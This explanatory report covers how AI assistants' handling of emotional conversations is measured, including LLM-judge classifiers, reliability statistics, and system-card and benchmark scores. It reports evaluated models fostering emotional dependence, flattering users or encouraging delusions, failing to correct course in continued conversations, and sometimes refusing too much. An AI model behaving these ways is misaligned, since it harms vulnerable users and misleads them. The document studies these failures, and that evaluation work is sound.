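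3. A program puts the question and the conversation into a prompt, marks the part to score and lists the permitted answers.
4. The model gives each possible next word a probability, and the program picks one, such as "yes" or "no".
5. The program converts the answers into numbers and combines them into a rate for each conversation, each user or the whole service.

The fourth step introduces chance. For the message "I'm quitting tomorrow. Tell me I'm right.", the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.4. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks a less likely word. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the most likely word, which here is "yes". At a temperature of 1, it picks "yes" in about six runs out of ten. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, and an evaluator who wants to keep a record of the uncertainty can record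 the 0.6 itself.

### OpenAI's EmoClassifiers

Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, applied this method to real conversations in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They wrote 25 classifiers, called EmoClassifiersV1, each a question that a language model answers with yes, no or unsure.

Five top-level classifiers cover the whole conversation and check for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low or high self-esteem, and possible dependence on the model. The other 20 check for specific cues. Twelve are about the user's messages, such as "Is the user actively seeking emotional support or comfort from the AI assistant?" Six are about the assistant's messages, including whether it uses a pet name such as "honey" or claims to be sentient. The last two are about exchanges, such as whether the user and the assistant adopt a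 title like "girlfriend". The instructions tell the model to ignore the content of any story the user wants help writing, and allow it to answer "no" when a message is too short to judge.

Each specific question belongs to one or more top-level classifiers. If all of them come back negative, the program skips the question and records a "no". This saves a lot of computation, because most conversations have little emotional content. But if the classifiers wrongly come back negative, the recorded "no" may be wrong too. The message about quitting doesn't mention loneliness or self-doubt, so the program might skip the question about seeking support.

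Combining the answers can create errors too. When the program scores messages one by one, it counts a cue as present in the conversation if any message triggers it. Suppose the model wrongly answers "yes" for 1% of messages, and its mistakes are independent. It would then wrongly flag about 10% of ten-message conversations and 63% of hundred-message ones. Phang and colleagues tested a correction, which asks how likely a random sample of K messages would be to include at least one "yes":

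adjusted score = 1 − C(N − m, K) / C(N, K)

N is the number of scored messages, m is the number that triggered the classifier, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose K messages from N. With K set to 10, one "yes" in 40 messages gives a score of 0.25 instead of 1. In the four-week trial that accompanied the chat-log analysis, the correction lowered the scores of the heaviest users relative to everyone else's but left the overall pattern much the same. In the chat-log analysis, the model judged each conversation in a single query.

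The validation against people was thin. Phang and colleagues checked each classifier on a small set of internal examples and published no figure for agreement with human raters. They describe the results as descriptive statistics about patterns of use, and accept that individual labels may be wrong. But errors don't simply cancel out in a large dataset. Suppose a cue occurs in 1% of conversations, and a classifier catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 conversations it would flag 90 correctly and 198 wrongly, so the measured rate would be 2.9%, nearly three times the true one. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this:

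true rate = (measured rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Without a properly labelled sample, nobody knows the classifier's error rates. Comparisons between groups are safer than absolute rates, as long as the classifier makes mistakes equally often in each group.

Published accounts of the project also differ on its size. In the body of their paper, Phang and colleagues report over 3 million conversations and roughly 36 million classifications. That is about 12 classifications per conversation, which is plausible because the skipping rule allows between five and 25 answers for each. The abstract gives over 4 million conversations, both in the copy on OpenAI's website and in the one on MIT's. The lower number is probably right, since the body of both versions supports it. OpenAI's blog post *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT*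 (2025) gives "nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions" without defining an interaction. That figure is closest to the 36 million classifications, so it is almost certainly not a number of conversations.

### Matching the chat logs with a survey

The best outside check on the classifiers was a survey of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. In November 2024, some of them saw a pop-up with 11 questions about how they regarded ChatGPT. OpenAI received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from a random sample of voice users and 1,743 from heavy users. Heavy users were people who had been among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages on at least one day. OpenAI used an internal user identifier to link the heavy users' answers to their classifier results, and nobody read the conversations.

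The comparison covered only about 400 people, far fewer than the headline number, because it was limited to heavy users who had answered the survey and held more than 80% of their conversations in English. Users who agreed with the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend" triggered the top-level classifiers more often, as well as the classifiers for seeking support and attributing human qualities to the chatbot.

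This is some evidence of convergent validity, but the survey and the classifiers overlap. The instructions for detecting loneliness list "referring to the chatbot as a friend" as an indicator, so the researchers partly asked the same question twice. Respondents also chose to take part, and the survey pop-up appeared only on the web, even though voice mode was at first available only on phones. None of the 11 questions covered how the user felt during a particular conversation, so the survey can't show whether the classifiers detect the emotions users actually felt.

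### Why averages hide the most emotional users

Phang and colleagues took about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English and calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered each classifier. For most classifiers, most of these users almost never triggered them, often doing so in less than 1% of conversations. Only the top tenth of users triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations.

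The average rate of emotional conversations doesn't show how they are spread across users. A rate of 5% could mean that one in twenty of each user's conversations is emotional, or that half are for one user in ten and none are for the rest. A company that looks only at the average could miss a serious change among that tenth of users. It should report the spread across users, and sample heavy users separately if it wants enough cases to study.

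The researchers ranked users separately for each classifier, so the users in the top tenth for pet names may not be the same as those in the top tenth for seeking support. Some of the concentration could also come from classifier error. If a classifier mistakes a user's running joke for affection, it will probably do so in every conversation that contains the joke, and that user will look intensely attached. The link with the survey makes it unlikely that such errors explain the whole pattern.

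In a separate set of 398,707 ChatGPT conversations, most classifiers detected cues 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text. The trial, which assigned people to voice or text, found no clear sign that voice makes people more emotional. Phang and colleagues suspect that people who want an emotional conversation choose voice.

### Single-run and averaged reliability

An evaluator can test an LLM judge's reliability by running it several times on the same transcript. Nothing about the user changes between runs, so all the variation in the scores is error. The usual statistic is an intraclass correlation, which researchers calculate from two quantities. The between-segment mean square is the variance of the segments' average scores, multiplied by the number of runs. The within-segment mean square shows how much the runs vary around their own segment's average. With k runs:

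single-run reliability = (between − within) / (between + (k − 1) × within)

averaged reliability = (between − within) / between

If the mean squares are 10 and 2 and there are four runs, the reliability of a single run is 8/16, or 0.50. Averaging the four runs cuts the noise variance to a quarter, which raises reliability to 8/10, or 0.80.

Single-run reliability applies to an assistant that adapts its tone during a conversation, because it usually has only one score to act on. Someone analysing last month's calls can run the judge four times and use the average, so the reliability of that average applies.

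### Testing 213 metrics on call-centre recordings

Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, ran this test on a large scale. The researchers, from the telecoms company Orange, divided 15 anonymised Polish call-centre calls, totalling 52 minutes, into 552 segments. They gave the audio and an accurate transcript to GPT-4o audio, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model scored every segment four times, at a temperature of 0.3, on 213 metrics ranging from word counts to valence, engagement and the agent's empathy.

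Only 31 metrics (14.6%) met the criterion of a single-run reliability of at least 0.90 in all three models. When the researchers averaged the four runs, 89 metrics reached 0.90 in all three.

Models can give different values for a metric even when each model's own scores are stable, so Krzemińska and colleagues also compared scores between models. For numerical metrics, they counted agreement as near-ideal if the typical difference between two models was no more than 5% of the metric's range. For yes-or-no metrics, they used Cohen's kappa. Only 9 of the 31 metrics had near-ideal agreement for every pair of models. With averaged scores, 19 of the 89 did. A company that replaces its judge with a newer model could therefore see users' apparent mood change suddenly. It can check for this before switching by scoring the same sample of old conversations with both models.

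The results varied enormously between metrics:

| Result | GPT-4o audio | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics with single-run reliability of at least 0.90 | 88 | 46 | 126 |
| Metrics with averaged reliability of at least 0.90 | 159 | 98 | 156 |
| Mean single-run reliability of affect metrics | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Single-run reliability: words in the current turn | 0.999 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
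| Single-run reliability: overall valence | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Single-run reliability: the agent's empathy | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Single-run reliability: average pitch | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| Single-run reliability: shift in valence | 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.03 |

More than half of the 31 successful metrics are counts or lengths, such as the number of words in a turn, and ordinary software can calculate most of these exactly. Of the 64 metrics the researchers classed as measures of affect, only the total number of words and the number of second-person pronouns met the criterion.

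Still, the low averages understate how well the models judged emotion, because the affect group includes acoustic quantities such as pitch, which signal-processing software measures precisely but a language model has to estimate. Valence was fairly stable and missed the criterion only because it scored 0.88 in one model. Arousal judged from the text was less stable, at about 0.69 to 0.84.

Scores for change were close to useless, and the reliability of the shift in valence was around zero in both Gemini models. A slightly negative value means that the runs differed from one another more than the segments did, and evaluators treat it as zero. Subtracting one score from another probably explains part of this, as it does with questionnaires taken before and after a chat. This is a problem for adaptive assistants, which would need to respond to sudden changes in the user's mood.

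To see what a reliability of 0.50 means for one user, suppose scores on a nine-point scale have a standard deviation of 2. The standard error of a single score is then:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability) = 2 × √0.5, or about 1.4 points

The difference between two runs on the same segment would have a standard deviation of 2 points, as large as the spread of the scores themselves. An assistant that softened its tone whenever the score fell by 2 points would often be responding to noise.

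The 0.78 for GPT-4o audio conflicts with the paper's appendix, where the individual affect values average a little over 0.6. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a reliability of 1.00 for all 15 metrics in the group on whether replies were semantically appropriate. Perfect repetition is surprising for such judgements at a temperature above 0. The researchers had turned caching off, but if the program reused earlier answers anyway, the count of 31 would be too high. All the segments came from 15 calls to one call centre, so they are less varied than 552 independent conversations would be.

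Krzemińska and colleagues call their measure of single-run reliability ICC(3,1), after Shrout and Fleiss's 1979 classification, but the formula they print is that classification's one-way form, ICC(1,1). ICC(3,1) replaces the within-segment mean square with a residual that leaves out constant differences between runs. If the fourth run scored every segment one point too high, this would lower ICC(1,1) but not ICC(3,1). Repeated runs of an unchanged model have no obvious reason to differ in this way, so the two values should be almost identical here. The one-way form arguably suits the study better, because the researchers rejected ordinary correlations partly for ignoring systematic shifts.

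All three models are now old, so these figures don't establish how reliable current judges are. Newer models aren't always more consistent. Mean single-run reliability for personalisation metrics fell from 0.98 with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 0.85 with 2.5 Flash, although it rose for most other groups of metrics. Repeating the test on a current model requires only a few runs on the same material and no human labels.

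The consistency of ratings depends on the task as well as the model. Krzemińska and colleagues cite an experiment by Cao and Kosinski in which ChatGPT-4 rated the personalities of 226 public figures. Over ten repetitions, the intraclass correlations ranged from 0.95 to 0.98. A model's training text contains a great deal about famous people, but a three-minute call from a stranger gives it much less information.

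### Repeatable scores can still be wrong

Suppose a judge scores the message about quitting as "confident" on all four runs, but the user is frightened. The scores are consistent but wrong because every run uses the same model and prompt and lacks the same information.

Low reliability limits how closely a judge's scores can correlate with an outside measure, but high reliability doesn't guarantee a close correlation. For example, the word count in the Orange study had almost perfect reliability, but that doesn't make it a good measure of distress.

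Agreement between models is somewhat better evidence, because different models can make different mistakes. Krzemińska and colleagues treat it as a counterpart to convergent validity. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text, and may interpret it in similar ways. Lowering the temperature to 0 makes the answers repeat but provides no evidence of validity, and a small change to the wording of the question may still reverse them. A more demanding test is to rephrase the question several times and check whether the answers stay the same. Phang and colleagues wrote alternative phrasings for some of the questions in EmoClassifiersV2, a later set of 53 classifiers.

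Krzemińska and colleagues did not test accuracy because they considered people an unstable reference point for interpretive questions. That objection is fair when a few annotators set the standard, but weaker when users report their own state. Model judges did well against users' own reports in the US study of 729 posts but badly in *SENSE-7*, so a judge needs to be tested separately for each construct and setting.

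### Do a judge's scores predict an outcome?

*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests a language model's ratings against purchases. The conversations came from a Chinese matchmaking service that sells subscriptions to parents seeking partners for their adult children. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the sales agent from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions. These scores measure the agent's conduct rather than the customer's state, but a model that rates users' emotions would need the same kind of test.

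A pilot with 14 conversations gave a misleading result because it mixed human and AI agents. Conversations that led to a sale had a lower average quality score (2.48) than those that didn't (2.70). Human agents made all three sales, while the AI agents sold nothing but scored well on remembering earlier details, which made quality appear to harm sales.

The main study used 60 conversations, all with human agents, and 25 ended in a purchase. The rank correlation with purchases was 0.37 for finding out what the customer needed and 0.35 for pacing, or judging when to push ahead and when to wait. Both remained statistically significant after a correction for testing seven dimensions. The correlations for empathy (0.18) and memory (0.02) were not significant. The overall score had a correlation of only 0.27 because it gave weight to dimensions with little or no connection to sales.

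Chen and colleagues then gave more weight to pacing and none to memory, which raised the overall correlation to 0.35. They had chosen those weights using the pilot, so the second sample was a partly independent test. However, they also compared six sets of weights on that sample and highlighted the best, which tends to overstate its correlation.

The estimates are very imprecise because they come from 60 conversations. An approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.57 for finding out needs and from −0.09 to 0.42 for empathy. The intervals overlap too much to show that empathy matters less. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the best single dimension was significantly better than the overall score.

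The sample also makes the scores look more useful than they would be in practice. Buyers made up 42% of the sample, but only 319 of the service's 59,316 conversations, or about 0.5%, ended in a verified purchase. If the gap in scores between buyers and non-buyers were the same across all the conversations, the correlation between the score for finding out needs and purchase would be about 0.05, because purchases are so rare.

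The outcome of the sale may also have influenced the judge's scores, because the judge saw the whole conversation, including whether the sale succeeded. It could have rated an agent's pacing higher when the customer agreed to pay. Hiding the end of each conversation from the judge would reduce this problem. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their test was concurrent and do not claim that the scores predict future sales.

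A purchase is also a doubtful sign that the conversation was good for the customer. Chen and colleagues describe elderly parents making financial decisions under emotional pressure, and a score that tracks sales may measure how well the agent applies that pressure. The user's own report soon after the conversation would be a more suitable criterion for a judge of distress. If the true correlation between the judge's scores and these reports were 0.2, an evaluator would need about 190 users to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

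## Testing whether an assistant's replies suit the user's emotional state

Developers can check an assistant's replies even when they can't be sure what the user feels. Before releasing a model, they run it through a large set of difficult conversations and count the acceptable replies. They publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. These tests are the industry's closest thing to a routine measure of emotional alignment. Most count how often the assistant avoids known mistakes, but a reply can avoid these and still not suit the user.

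### From a written policy to a compliance rate

Testing begins with a written policy, such as the detailed guides described in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). These guides, which the company calls taxonomies, set out what sensitive conversations look like and which replies are desirable or undesirable. The taxonomy for emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment to the assistant at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. In one example, a user prefers talking to AIs over real people. The recommended reply is to thank the user, explain that an assistant can add to human company but shouldn't replace it, and ask what makes these conversations feel easier.

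Staff next collect conversations that earlier models handled badly. The model under test writes a reply to each one, and another language model, the grader, decides whether the reply breaks the policy. The score is a simple proportion:

compliance rate = replies that do not break the policy / all replies scored

OpenAI deliberately tests models on hard cases, because a random sample of chats would include very few users who show signs of attachment. If most models handled those few well, their scores would hardly differ. The company therefore warns that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic, and a score of 0.96 doesn't mean that ChatGPT mishandles 4% of attached users.

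A high score also doesn't mean that the replies suited the user. If a user writes "I'm quitting tomorrow. Tell me I'm right." and the assistant answers "You're right. You've put up with this long enough. Go.", the reply would probably pass a test of emotional reliance, because it does nothing to make the user depend on the assistant. A cold "That's up to you" would probably pass too.

Whether a reply passes also depends on the company's policy, so an affectionate reply that is acceptable for an adult could fail when the user is a teenager. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that the company has a stricter policy on emotional reliance for users it believes are under 18, and trains its models not to engage in romantic roleplay with them.

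### OpenAI's emotional-reliance scores

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced the emotional-reliance test in October. The August version of GPT-5 scored 0.507 and the October update scored 0.976, so the share of replies that broke the policy fell by about 95%.

Other estimates of the same update's effect were smaller. OpenAI put the reduction in live traffic at about 80%. Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesired answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, in a sample of 507. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because GPT-4o is a different baseline from the August GPT-5. But the automated test should show the largest improvement anyway, because it measured the model against the same taxonomies OpenAI used to train it.

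The test also changed. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave the August GPT-5 a score of 0.688 instead of 0.507. The label refers to the same model version, so the difference probably came from the conversations or the grader. This difference was more than four times the drop the card reported between the October GPT-5 (0.986) and the new GPT-5.1 Instant (0.945). OpenAI now tells readers not to compare scores across cards. Comparing models within the same table is fairer because OpenAI scored them together.

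Those early tests used fixed conversations. The previous turns were already in place, often with bad replies from older models, and the grader scored only the final reply. Such a test shows how a model responds to a bad situation but not whether it would have created one.

By August 2026, OpenAI was also using simulated users, which it describes as realistic but adversarial. A language model plays the user and responds to what the assistant writes, so the conversation can improve or deteriorate. The grader checks every reply from the assistant, and the score is the share that comply.

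On this test GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.961 for emotional reliance, down from 0.989 for its predecessor, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, and 0.901 for self-harm, down from 0.967. Violations roughly tripled in both cases, from 1.1% to 3.9% of replies and from 3.3% to 9.9%, but OpenAI reported only the self-harm decline as statistically significant.

If replies were independent, a drop from 0.989 to 0.961 would be significant at the usual 5% level with about 240 replies from each model. OpenAI doesn't give the size of the test, but the result suggests that it contained less information than 240 independent replies per model, either because there were few conversations or because the violations came in clusters.

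OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares a new voice model, GPT-Live-1, with the older Advanced Voice Mode on two sets of prompts. On recordings from real users, the new model had a lower emotional-reliance score (0.82 versus 0.88), but the difference was not statistically significant. On synthetic prompts that OpenAI had generated from its own policies, the new model scored higher (0.91 versus 0.72).

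OpenAI explains that real users bring longer histories, more ambiguous situations and persistent attempts to steer the model, while synthetic prompts present clearer risks. The real recordings are therefore better evidence of how the model will behave with customers, and the model showed no improvement on them. OpenAI also says it transcribed the real recordings before scoring the replies, so the test may miss a tone of voice that doesn't suit the user.

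| Date of card | Conversations | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Fixed, difficult | GPT-5 (August): 0.507 | GPT-5 (October): 0.976 |
| November 2025 | Fixed, difficult | GPT-5 (October): 0.986 | GPT-5.1 Instant: 0.945 |
| July 2026 | Real voice recordings | Advanced Voice Mode: 0.88 | GPT-Live-1: 0.82 |
| July 2026 | Synthetic voice prompts | Advanced Voice Mode: 0.72 | GPT-Live-1: 0.91 |
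| August 2026 | Simulated users | GPT-5.5 Instant (June): 0.989 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.961 |

Newer models have partly reversed the August decline. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three simulated-user tests, which cover emotional reliance, self-harm and other mental-health emergencies. The cheaper GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did not differ significantly from the GPT-5.6 models they replaced.

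### When offline tests and live traffic disagree

Offline evaluation uses prepared or simulated conversations before release, and online measurement uses live traffic. The two can give different results for the same model. OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol with live users, despite the large offline decline. In the November 2025 results for emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored slightly worse than its predecessor offline (0.785 against 0.812), but OpenAI measured an improvement online, with high statistical confidence.

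One explanation is that real users rarely push the model as hard as a simulated adversary does. Another is that the product has extra safeguards around the model, which OpenAI leaves out of its standard offline tests. The online experiment may also be too small to detect the problem. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. If 1% of the replies to those messages broke the policy, a million replies overall would include about five violations. If a new model doubled the rate, they would include about ten, and chance alone produces a gap of that size fairly often.

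A finding of "no increase online" is weak reassurance unless the developer also publishes the smallest increase the experiment could have detected. OpenAI acknowledges that its early online estimates have wide error bars, and it keeps measuring after launch, when traffic is much higher.

Stamatis and colleagues (2026) also found that failures were far more common in tests than in real use. They ran four published safety tests on a mental-health support chatbot and a leading general-purpose model, then audited more than 20,000 real conversations with the chatbot. Some of the team, including Stamatis, work for Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot and has an obvious interest in that conclusion. An audit can also miss failures. Still, one would expect more failures in tests when testers choose hard cases.

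### A good rate per reply can hide many bad conversations

In a conversation of 20 replies, a model that complies 96.1% of the time has 20 chances to make a mistake. If each reply were independent, the chance of a conversation with no violations would be:

0.961²⁰ ≈ 0.45

Only 45% of conversations would be free of violations, compared with about 80% at the predecessor's per-reply rate of 0.989, because a small drop in that rate compounds over many replies.

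But replies in a conversation aren't independent. The assistant bases each reply partly on its earlier ones, so a model that has already declared its affection for the user is likely to do so again. Some simulated users are also harder to handle. Violations therefore tend to cluster, so more conversations have none and the rest have more. The table gives the share of 20-reply conversations without any violation under three assumptions.

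| How the violations are spread | GPT-5.5 Instant, June (0.989) | GPT-5.6 Sol (0.961) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently across all replies | 80% | 45% |
| Five in every affected conversation | 96% | 84% |
| Every reply in every affected conversation | 99% | 96% |

The length of 20 is an illustration, since OpenAI doesn't publish the length of its simulated conversations. The published rate is compatible with every row, but the rows describe very different products. In the first row, many users see an occasional lapse, while in the last, one user in 25 spends a whole conversation with an assistant that encourages dependence, which is probably worse for that user than a single lapse.

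Publishing the share of conversations with at least one violation would remove most of this uncertainty. OpenAI already uses a stricter count in its multi-turn test for jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into giving harmful help), where the model passes only if it resists every attack in a series.

All of these figures still come from a deliberately hard test. They can't be converted into the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

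### Clinicians disagree about good replies

The grader applies a policy, but people have to judge whether that policy describes good care. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care practitioners helped OpenAI do this by writing ideal replies, rating real ones or advising on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies involving mental health, emotional reliance and suicide. They agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable in 71% to 77% of cases.

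OpenAI calls this fair reliability. Agreement of 74% would give a Cohen's kappa of 0.48 if the clinicians rated half of the replies undesirable, but only 0.19 if they rated a fifth undesirable.

Some of this disagreement probably reflects real differences in clinical judgement. One clinician may want the assistant to mention a therapist at the first sign of distress, while another may think this ends the conversation too early. More detailed instructions could make raters agree, but only by requiring them all to apply one of these views.

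A compliance score of 0.976 therefore means that a grader rated almost all of the replies acceptable under OpenAI's policy. Clinicians might accept a different share, and running the grader repeatedly can't show what that share is. Developers could publish how often the grader's ratings match those of a panel of clinicians, separately for each model, so that readers could check whether the ratings are biased towards one model's style.

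### Why most flags for rare attachment are wrong

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports more than a billion weekly users. If 0.15% of them still show these signs, that is around 1.5 million people a week.

Finding them is difficult because they are so rare. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 95%, meaning that it catches 95% of attached users, and a specificity of 99%, meaning that it correctly clears 99% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 are attached and 99,850 are not:

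- The detector correctly flags 0.95 × 150, or about 143 users.
- It wrongly flags 0.01 × 99,850, or about 999 users.
- The share of flags that are correct is 143 / (143 + 999), or about 12.5%.

Only about one flag in eight is correct. For single messages, where the rate is 0.03%, the same accuracy would make about one flag in 36 correct. OpenAI makes the same general point by comparing detection to testing for rare diseases, and adds that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases.

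Improving specificity helps much more than improving sensitivity. Sensitivity of 100% would still leave only about 13% of flags correct, while specificity of 99.86% would make about half of them correct. A second check with the same accuracy as the first could raise the share of correct flags to about 93% if the two checks' mistakes were independent. Mistakes from two prompts to the same language model would not be independent.

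If the true share is 0.15%, as OpenAI estimates, a detector with a specificity of 99% would flag about 1.1% of users, more than seven times as many. OpenAI's estimate must therefore come from a detector with far fewer false alarms or from a calculation that corrects for them. The company doesn't publish the error rates behind the estimate, and warns that the figure may change materially as its methods improve.

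The error rate a developer can accept depends on what a flag triggers. Sending seven unnecessary reminders to take a break for every useful one may be tolerable, but sending unnecessary messages to a user's parents at the same rate would not be.

### Anthropic's tests of long and damaged conversations

Anthropic has published several kinds of test for conversations about suicide and self-harm. One gives Claude a single message with no history. Another follows a conversation over several turns and checks whether Claude asks clarifying questions, offers resources without being overbearing, and avoids both refusing too much and revealing too much. Because this second test checks for more than violations, it comes closer to measuring whether a reply suited the user.

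The third test uses real conversations that users shared through the feedback button, some of which older Claude models handled badly. A newer model has to continue each conversation from the middle, with the earlier replies presented as its own. Anthropic explains that models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have written, which makes it harder for them to change direction.

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
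|---|---|---|---|
| One message, clear risk | 97.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Several turns | 56% | 78% | 86% |
| Continuing a real conversation | 36% | 73% | 91% |

These models date from 2025, so the scores don't describe current versions of Claude. The gaps between the rows matter more. Opus 4.1 responded appropriately in little more than half of the longer scenarios, though tests on single messages alone would have made it look almost perfect.

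Anthropic's 86% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.961, because Anthropic counts scenarios and OpenAI counts replies. If each scenario had 20 independent replies and one bad reply was enough to fail it, a pass rate of 86% for scenarios would mean that about 99.2% of replies passed. The companies also use different topics, policies and graders, so even the converted figures couldn't be used to rank their models.

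Anthropic uses an automated audit to test for sycophancy and encouragement of delusions. One Claude model plays a user in a worrying scenario for dozens of exchanges, another model grades the transcript, and people spot-check the grades. Lower scores are better, and Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 scored 70% to 85% lower than Opus 4.1. These scores are relative, so they don't show how often the models flattered users.

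The same models did far worse when Anthropic asked them to continue older conversations that might contain sycophancy. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of cases, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes these results partly to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more and found that this could feel excessive to users.

The company had not filtered these conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed no correction and the ideal score could be well below 100%. Still, a developer could describe Opus 4.5 as a great improvement or a frequent failure by choosing which of the two tests to report.

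### Public benchmarks

Tests that a company designs and runs on its own models are hard for outsiders to check. Public benchmarks let people compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and some cover a wider range of behaviour.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues from the MIT Media Lab and several universities, is the broadest benchmark. It combines 26 existing benchmarks into 809 metrics, each covering one observable behaviour classed as beneficial or harmful. Simulated users from varied backgrounds talk to a model over several turns, and an LLM judge decides whether the behaviour occurred.

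Across 48,540 conversations, the ten models displayed desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1%. Emotional support was a common strength, while support for users' own learning was the weakest area. The models differed much more in avoiding harmful behaviour (a range of 38.6 percentage points) than in being helpful (15.9 points).

The project also had experts check the judge, and their majority vote agreed with it in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. System cards should include figures like this. This level of agreement was probably easier to reach than the same level between individual clinicians, because a majority vote removes some of the experts' own inconsistency and each metric concerns one specific behaviour.

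The overall ranking deserves less confidence. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues found that it changed with the choice of benchmarks, the user's age and the weight given to each metric. The total averages six conversations per metric for each model. A model that passes all six could still fail more than a third of the time in the long run, so the broad averages are more reliable than the individual entries.

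In August 2026, the research organisation Transluce published an evaluation that scored 77 model variants from several companies on 14 behaviours. It used more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggled with less clear-cut requests, such as fiction or roleplay about suicide. A user may be writing a novel or using a character to describe their own plans, and it may not be clear from the text which.

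OpenAI and Anthropic gave Transluce anonymised information about how real users seek mental-health support, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Both companies and Google DeepMind also gave it access to study how the interfaces researchers usually test differ from the consumer apps. This addresses a common weakness of outside tests, but it makes the evaluators depend on the companies for part of their evidence.

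Most people who want emotional support are not in an emergency. OpenAI built MentalHealthBench with more than 80 licensed experts to cover everyday stress, difficult relationships and people who are helping someone else. Its criteria for a good reply include practical judgement and respect for the user's choices. The message about quitting fits this benchmark better than a test of self-harm or attachment. By October 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) had reported MentalHealthBench results alongside the simulated-user tests.

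### How the user felt and fared afterwards

None of these tests measures how the replies affected a person. A simulated user can write "thanks, I feel better", but it has no feelings or daily life in which the evaluator could check for an improvement. In fixed conversations, the real user never saw the new model's reply. Clinicians and graders judge the text, so at best they predict how someone would react to it.

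Those predictions can be wrong even for a textbook reply. A user who is told "I hope you'll talk to a friend about this too" may call a friend, or may feel dismissed and stop looking for help. A grader would give both conversations the same score. Under many safety policies, the standard referral message that one *SENSE-7* participant took as a refusal to help would count as a success.

Developers could collect some of the missing evidence during experiments they already run. Before a launch, OpenAI gives different versions of a model to different users and compares the replies. It could also ask consenting users the next day how they feel and whether they have spoken to anyone else about the problem. Users who are attached to the assistant would be hard to study this way. If they make up 0.15% of users, a random sample would need about 133,000 respondents per version to include 200 of them,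 and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Everyday emotional conversations are far more common, so a developer could begin with those.

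## Measuring whether a user's intent is clear and was understood

A reply can suit a user's mood and still answer the wrong question. If a user who plans to quit smoking writes "I'm quitting tomorrow. Tell me I'm right," an assistant may write kindly about difficult employers. To learn from that mistake, an evaluator has to know whether the message was too vague for anyone to understand or the assistant missed something.

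Intent clarity is how clearly the evidence shows what the user wants, while intent recovery is how often the system ends up acting on what the user wanted. The two can differ because an assistant may misread a clear request or ask a question that resolves an unclear one. A single score for "understanding" combines them, so it can fall just because users start sending vaguer messages.

### Systems with a fixed list of intents

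The oldest measures come from task-oriented dialogue systems, which do a narrow job such as booking restaurants. Developers list everything a user can ask for (the intents) and the details each request needs (the slots). In "Book a table for four in Leeds on Friday at seven", the intent is to book a table, and the slots are party size, town, day and time. Evaluators compare the system's output with labels written by people, using three standard scores:

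- Intent accuracy is the share of messages for which the system picks the right intent.
- Slot F1 combines precision (the share of filled slots that are right) and recall (the share of the user's details that the system caught). If the system fills three slots and gets two of the four details right, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.57.
- Joint goal accuracy is the share of turns at which every slot is right, including those from earlier turns.

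Joint goal accuracy is much stricter than the other two measures. If the system gets each of four slots right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets all four right only 81% of the time. That strictness makes sense for a booking, since a table reserved for the wrong day is useless.

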